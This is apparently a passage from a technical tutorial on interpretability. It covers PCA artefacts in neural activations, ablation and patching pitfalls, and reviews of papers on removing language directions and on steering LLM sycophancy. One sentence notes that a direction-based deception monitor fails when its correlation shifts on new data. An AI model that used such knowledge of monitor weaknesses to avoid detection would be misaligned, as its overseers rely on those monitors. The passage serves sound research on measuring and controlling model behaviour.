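A component can also look like a wave only because the data are smooth, much as the circle of months came from correlations between neighbouring months. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, describe how Shinn showed this with signals that were smooth in time or space, and with brief signals shifted in time. The smoothness and the shifts caused PCA to return oscillating components, which Shinn calls phantom oscillations.

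*Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* includes a short derivation for shifted signals. Suppose every neuron i responds with the same bell-shaped signal z(t), multiplied by its own strength aᵢ, but researchers record the neurons in different sessions, so that each response is shifted by a small time τᵢ. Then

yᵢ(t) = aᵢ z(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢ z(t) + aᵢτᵢ z′(t)

Without the shifts, one component would describe all the neurons. The shifts add a second component that follows z′, the slope of the bell, which is positive on one side and negative on the other, like one cycle of a wave. If the shifts have a standard deviation one-third of the bell's and are unrelated to the strengths, the second component has about 5% as much variance as the first. PCA on emotion scores, with one row per story and one column per token position, could produce a similar extra component if the emotional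 turning point came slightly earlier in some stories than in others.

Random drift across layers also produces waves in the principal component scores. If the layers added independent random vectors to the residual stream, an activation would follow a random walk from layer to layer. For a long random walk in many dimensions, the kth principal component explains about 6/(π²k²) of the variance, or about 61%, 15% and 7% for the first three. The scores on the first two components follow a half and a full cosine cycle, respectively, so plotting them against each other gives a smooth parabola even though every step was random. The blog post *the purposeful drunkard* points out that random-walk behaviour across layers means the analyst has found no pattern in how the layers process the data.

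A simulated random walk with steps of the same length is a suitable baseline for such plots. A wave shape alone is weak evidence of real structure, although a process that moves through distinct stages can also produce one. Dyer and Kording show three datasets with identical principal components: an ordinary Gaussian cloud, a mixture of several clouds and the outline of a dinosaur.

### Features of the activations or features of the model

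A more general objection is that any method that analyses one layer's activations in isolation finds features of the activations, which describe how the activations are distributed, rather than features of the model, which later layers use in their computations.

Suppose a layer holds two numbers, x and y, each with variance 1, and their correlation in the data is 0.9. Later layers use only x. The first principal component is (1, 1)/√2 and explains 95% of the variance, but the correlation it reflects plays no part in the network's computation. Lampinen and colleagues found unused information in a real network. A linear probe could recover their easy feature with at least 98% accuracy from the last hidden layer of an untrained network.

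The way a network computes something can also create directions of variation that don't affect its output. Suppose ten neurons together approximate x², and the output depends only on a single weighted sum of them. The activations also vary in other directions, as by-products of the approximation. PCA on the ten neurons doesn't use the output weights, so it can't identify which direction affects the output.

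Interventions can show which features the network uses, but this only partly answers the objection. In the example with x and y, removing the first principal component removes 95% of the variance of x, so the component passes the intervention test. This shows that the component overlaps with something the network uses, but not that the network treats x and y as a single feature.

Another reply is that a description can be useful even if it divides up the information differently from the network. For example, a deception monitor needs only a direction that tracks deception reliably. But the correlation it relies on may change in new data, and the monitor would then fail. A further reply is that weights have no meaning without data, since the same weights could distinguish cats from dogs or safe requests from dangerous ones. Activations are therefore a reasonable place to start, provided the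 analyst then brings in information about later layers.

### Removing, keeping and replacing a component

Let P be the matrix that projects onto the subspace being tested, u a direction of length 1 inside it, and h* the activation from a different input. The main interventions are:

| Intervention | New activation |
|---|---|
| removal to zero | h − Ph |
| removal to the mean (mean ablation) | h − P(h − μ) |
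| keeping only the mean and the subspace | μ + P(h − μ) |
| steering | h + αu |
| patching | h − Ph + Ph* |

Zero ablation and mean ablation can give very different results. If activations average 20 along u with a standard deviation of 1, zero ablation moves them by about 20 standard deviations, far outside their range in training. Mean ablation typically moves them by about one standard deviation.

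Setting a component to zero tests whether the network relies on it at all, including its constant part, while mean ablation, which replaces the component with its average, tests whether the network relies on how it varies between inputs. The massive activations in LLaMA2-7B illustrate the difference, since the model relies on them even though they barely vary with the text.

Mean ablation can also create unusual activations. If a feature is +3 on half of inputs and −3 on the other half, mean ablation sets it to 0, a value it never takes. Patching in the feature's value from a randomly chosen input avoids this, though that value can still form an unusual combination with the rest of the activation.

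The network may still use a component whose removal has no effect, because another direction could hold the same information. The earlier comparisons showed that steering has the opposite weakness, since a vector can change the output even if the network doesn't normally use that direction. The two tests are therefore more informative together.

The usual control is to remove a random subspace of the same dimension. But a small random subspace contains very little of the variance, so removing it rarely harms the network's performance. Removing leading principal components, fitted without labels, is a stricter control because it also changes the activations considerably.

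Fitting the subspace and choosing the layer, number of components and strength all require held-out data. Even if none of 40 settings has any real effect, the best of them will look better than the original model on the benchmark used to choose it.

Finally, the residual needs its own test. Keeping only the chosen subspace shows whether it is sufficient but not whether it is necessary, which can be tested by keeping only the residual.

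### Patching can activate an unused pathway

Even a successful patch can be misleading. For example, a network could compute three numbers from an input x: d = x, m = 0 and r = x, and then output 2m + r. The output normally depends only on r, because the formula doesn't include d, and m, which would affect the output if it changed, is always 0.

Now patch the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines d and m, from a run with x = 1 into a run with x = −1:

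| Run | d | m | r | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| x = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x = −1 after patching d and m together | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| x = −1 after patching r | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Patching this direction changes the output exactly as patching r does. The patch turns the difference in d between the two runs into a change in m, which activates a normally dormant pathway. Removing the direction is also misleading, because it makes the output 0 for both inputs, as if the direction had contained all the information about x.

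Patching only d or only m has no effect, which reveals the problem. Another warning sign is that m = 1 never occurs in an ordinary run.

Defenders of subspace patching reply that the distinction between used and unused parts depends on how the analyst splits the direction. The example partly supports them. The output depends only on the activation's component along (0, 2, 1). Only 20% of the squared length of the genuine direction, r, lies along (0, 2, 1), compared with 40% for the misleading one, so a direction can have a large part that doesn't affect the output without being an illusion. If we split the misleading direction into the part along (0, 2, 1) and a remainder, patching the first part has the full effect.

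They also argue, correctly, that a successful patch shows that the subspace controls the output. That may be enough for steering, but not for explaining how the network computes its output on ordinary inputs, where m stays at 0.

Principal components are less vulnerable to this problem than subspaces trained to change the output. If a component v has variance λ, its squared cosine with any other direction is at most the variance along that direction divided by λ. A leading component therefore overlaps very little with any direction along which the activations hardly vary. This bound doesn't apply to subspaces found by distributed alignment search, the trained method that did best in the earlier benchmark.

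### Removing language from activations

*Beyond Accuracy* (Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues, 2026) applied several of these tests to the directions that represent language. Earlier work had suggested that suppressing these directions in the middle layers improves a model's mathematical reasoning in languages other than English. The paper used 7,500 competition problems to find the directions and 250 grade-school problems to test them, both in the same 11 languages. It took activations from the last token of each prompt in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

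They built subspaces in two ways. For the first, they took the differences between the languages' average activations, which span at most ten dimensions. For the second, they subtracted each problem's mean activation across all its translations from the activation for each translation, scaled the results to length 1 and ran PCA.

Each subspace was scored by taking the difference between the activations for two translations of the same problem and computing the share of its squared length that lay inside the subspace. In the intermediate layers where this share was lowest, ten dimensions captured 24% to 45% with the first method and 30% to 46% with the second. Ordinary PCA, which uses no labels, captured more than the first method in two of the four models. The subspaces therefore capture language differences far better than random ones do, but partly because those differences lie along directions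 of large variance.

The researchers then removed each ten-dimensional subspace to zero and tested whether a linear probe could still identify the language. A frozen probe, trained on the original activations, often failed. These are its accuracies in percent at one layer per model, where guessing gives about 9%:

| Model | Language means | Translation differences | PCA without labels | Random subspace |
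|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.7 | 44.1 | 36.4 | 100 |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.3 | 29.6 | 18.6 | 100 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 94.6 | 92.5 | 99.2 | 100 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 33.7 | 49.4 | 29.1 | 100 |

A probe retrained on the altered activations was right at least 99.7% of the time in every setting, so the language information was still there in other directions. The frozen probe's failure shows only that the removal disturbed the directions it had learned to use. In the table, removing components found without labels damaged the frozen probe about as much as removing language directions did, which is why a random subspace is too easy a control.

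The change of dataset may explain part of the retrained probe's success. Removing all differences between the language means would make the means identical on the competition problems, so no linear probe could beat guessing there, as with LEACE. The means could still differ in other directions on the grade-school problems. The result is therefore good evidence that the removal fails to transfer to new text, which is what matters in practice.

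To test the effect on behaviour, Punglia and colleagues tried 37 versions of the intervention on Qwen2.5-7B. They counted an answer as a joint success only if it was correct and in the language of the question:

| Intervention | Correct | In the right language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 62.8% | 99.8% | 62.6% |
| ten dimensions, half strength | 65.8% | 80.6% | 53.8% |
| one dimension, full strength | 64.5% | 99.3% | 64.2% |

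The second row had the highest accuracy of all 37 versions, but about a fifth of its answers were in the wrong language. The model may have done better partly by switching to a language it handles more easily. Replacing the worked examples and the answer cue in the prompt with English ones raised accuracy by 1.8 points and reduced the share of answers in the right language by 65 points.

Answer length could also contribute. The experiment limited answers to 512 tokens, and without any intervention, 79% of the Telugu answers reached the limit. If English answers need fewer tokens, switching to English would let the model finish more answers.

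The one-dimensional version improved joint success by 1.6 points. Punglia and colleagues used the same 250 problems to choose this version and to test it, so they say the gain needs confirmation on new data.

### A residual needed to control sycophancy

In *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested a subspace and its residual separately. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. The researchers made 200 pairs of multiple-choice prompts, all ending with the answer A. In one prompt of each pair, A was the user's mistaken suggestion, and in the other it was the answer the model gave when the user's opinion wasn't included. They ran PCA on the differences in activations and kept 100 or 150 components, depending on the model.

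While the model answers, the method multiplies the part of the activation in this subspace by β² and the residual by β:

new activation = μ + β²P(h − μ) + βr

Setting β to 1 changes nothing. Larger values should make the model more honest and smaller ones more sycophantic. The test covered three models and three datasets, with six values of β from 0.5 to 1.8. These are the averages, with changes in percentage points:

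| Version | Largest rise in honest answers | Largest fall in honest answers | Rank correlation with β |
|---|---|---|---|
| subspace and residual | 13.5 | 18.0 | +0.92 |
| only the subspace | 6.9 | 25.0 | −0.21 |
| only the residual | 9.5 | 11.0 | +0.18 |

The full method changed honesty much more predictably than either part alone. With only the subspace, the large fall in honesty was partly due to the models breaking down. At β = 1.8, Llama on two datasets and Gemma on one gave almost no honest or sycophantic answers.

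Chen and colleagues conclude that both parts are essential. The result shows that the model needs the residual to function, but it is weak evidence that the residual represents sycophancy. The residual made up roughly 40% to 54% of the squared length of the activations on the prompts used to find the subspace, and deleting that much of an activation would probably disrupt any behaviour.

The choice of μ makes the disruption worse. According to the paper's formulas, μ is the average of the paired differences, not the average activation, so much of the large offset shared by all activations ends up in the residual. Keeping only the subspace therefore removes much of that offset too, which is closer to zero ablation than to mean ablation. Centring the differences also means that the average difference between sycophantic and honest prompts does not affect the choice of components, as in the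 earlier example with answer letters.

The overall scaling could itself have an effect. Later layers normalise their input, so multiplying the whole activation by β barely changes what they read, but it changes the size of their outputs relative to the activation they are added to. None of the reported ablations scaled both parts equally or changed one part while leaving the other at its normal strength. Those comparisons would show how much of the control comes from the subspace.

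### Ranking directions by relevance

An analyst who wants components that matter to the output can include the output in the criterion. The simplest way is to keep the ordinary principal components and rank them by λⱼcⱼ² instead of λⱼ. In the first example of this section, this ranking puts the component with variance 0.1 first.

Relevance-weighted components go further and choose new directions. Let g be the gradient of some output with respect to the activation h. To a first approximation, the part of h along a direction u contributes (u·h)(u·g) to that output. Averaged over the data, this equals uᵀMu, with

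M = average of ½(hgᵀ + ghᵀ)

The relevance-weighted components are the eigenvectors of M, the directions that M only stretches or shrinks. They are orthogonal, and the first has the largest average contribution. Uncentred PCA uses the average of hhᵀ instead of M, so the only difference is that M replaces one copy of the activation h with the gradient g.

For example, suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have mean 0 and variances of 100 and 0.1, and each feeds its own output, with weights of 0.01 and 1. If the quantity of interest is half the sum of the squared outputs, the gradient is (0.0001h₁, h₂). M then has 0.01 and 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the second coordinate ranks first.

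Gradients alone can also be enough. If the output is a single weighted sum of the activations, with weight vector w, every gradient equals w, and uncentred PCA on the gradients returns the direction of w. This works for the ten neurons that approximate x², where PCA on the activations failed.

A component that is relevant to one output under this criterion may be irrelevant to another, so the analyst has to choose the output first. Large positive and negative contributions can cancel in the average. Gradients describe only small changes. When a model gives an answer a probability close to 1, the gradient of that probability is close to zero, even for a component whose removal would change the answer. Relevance-weighted components therefore need the same intervention tests on held-out data.
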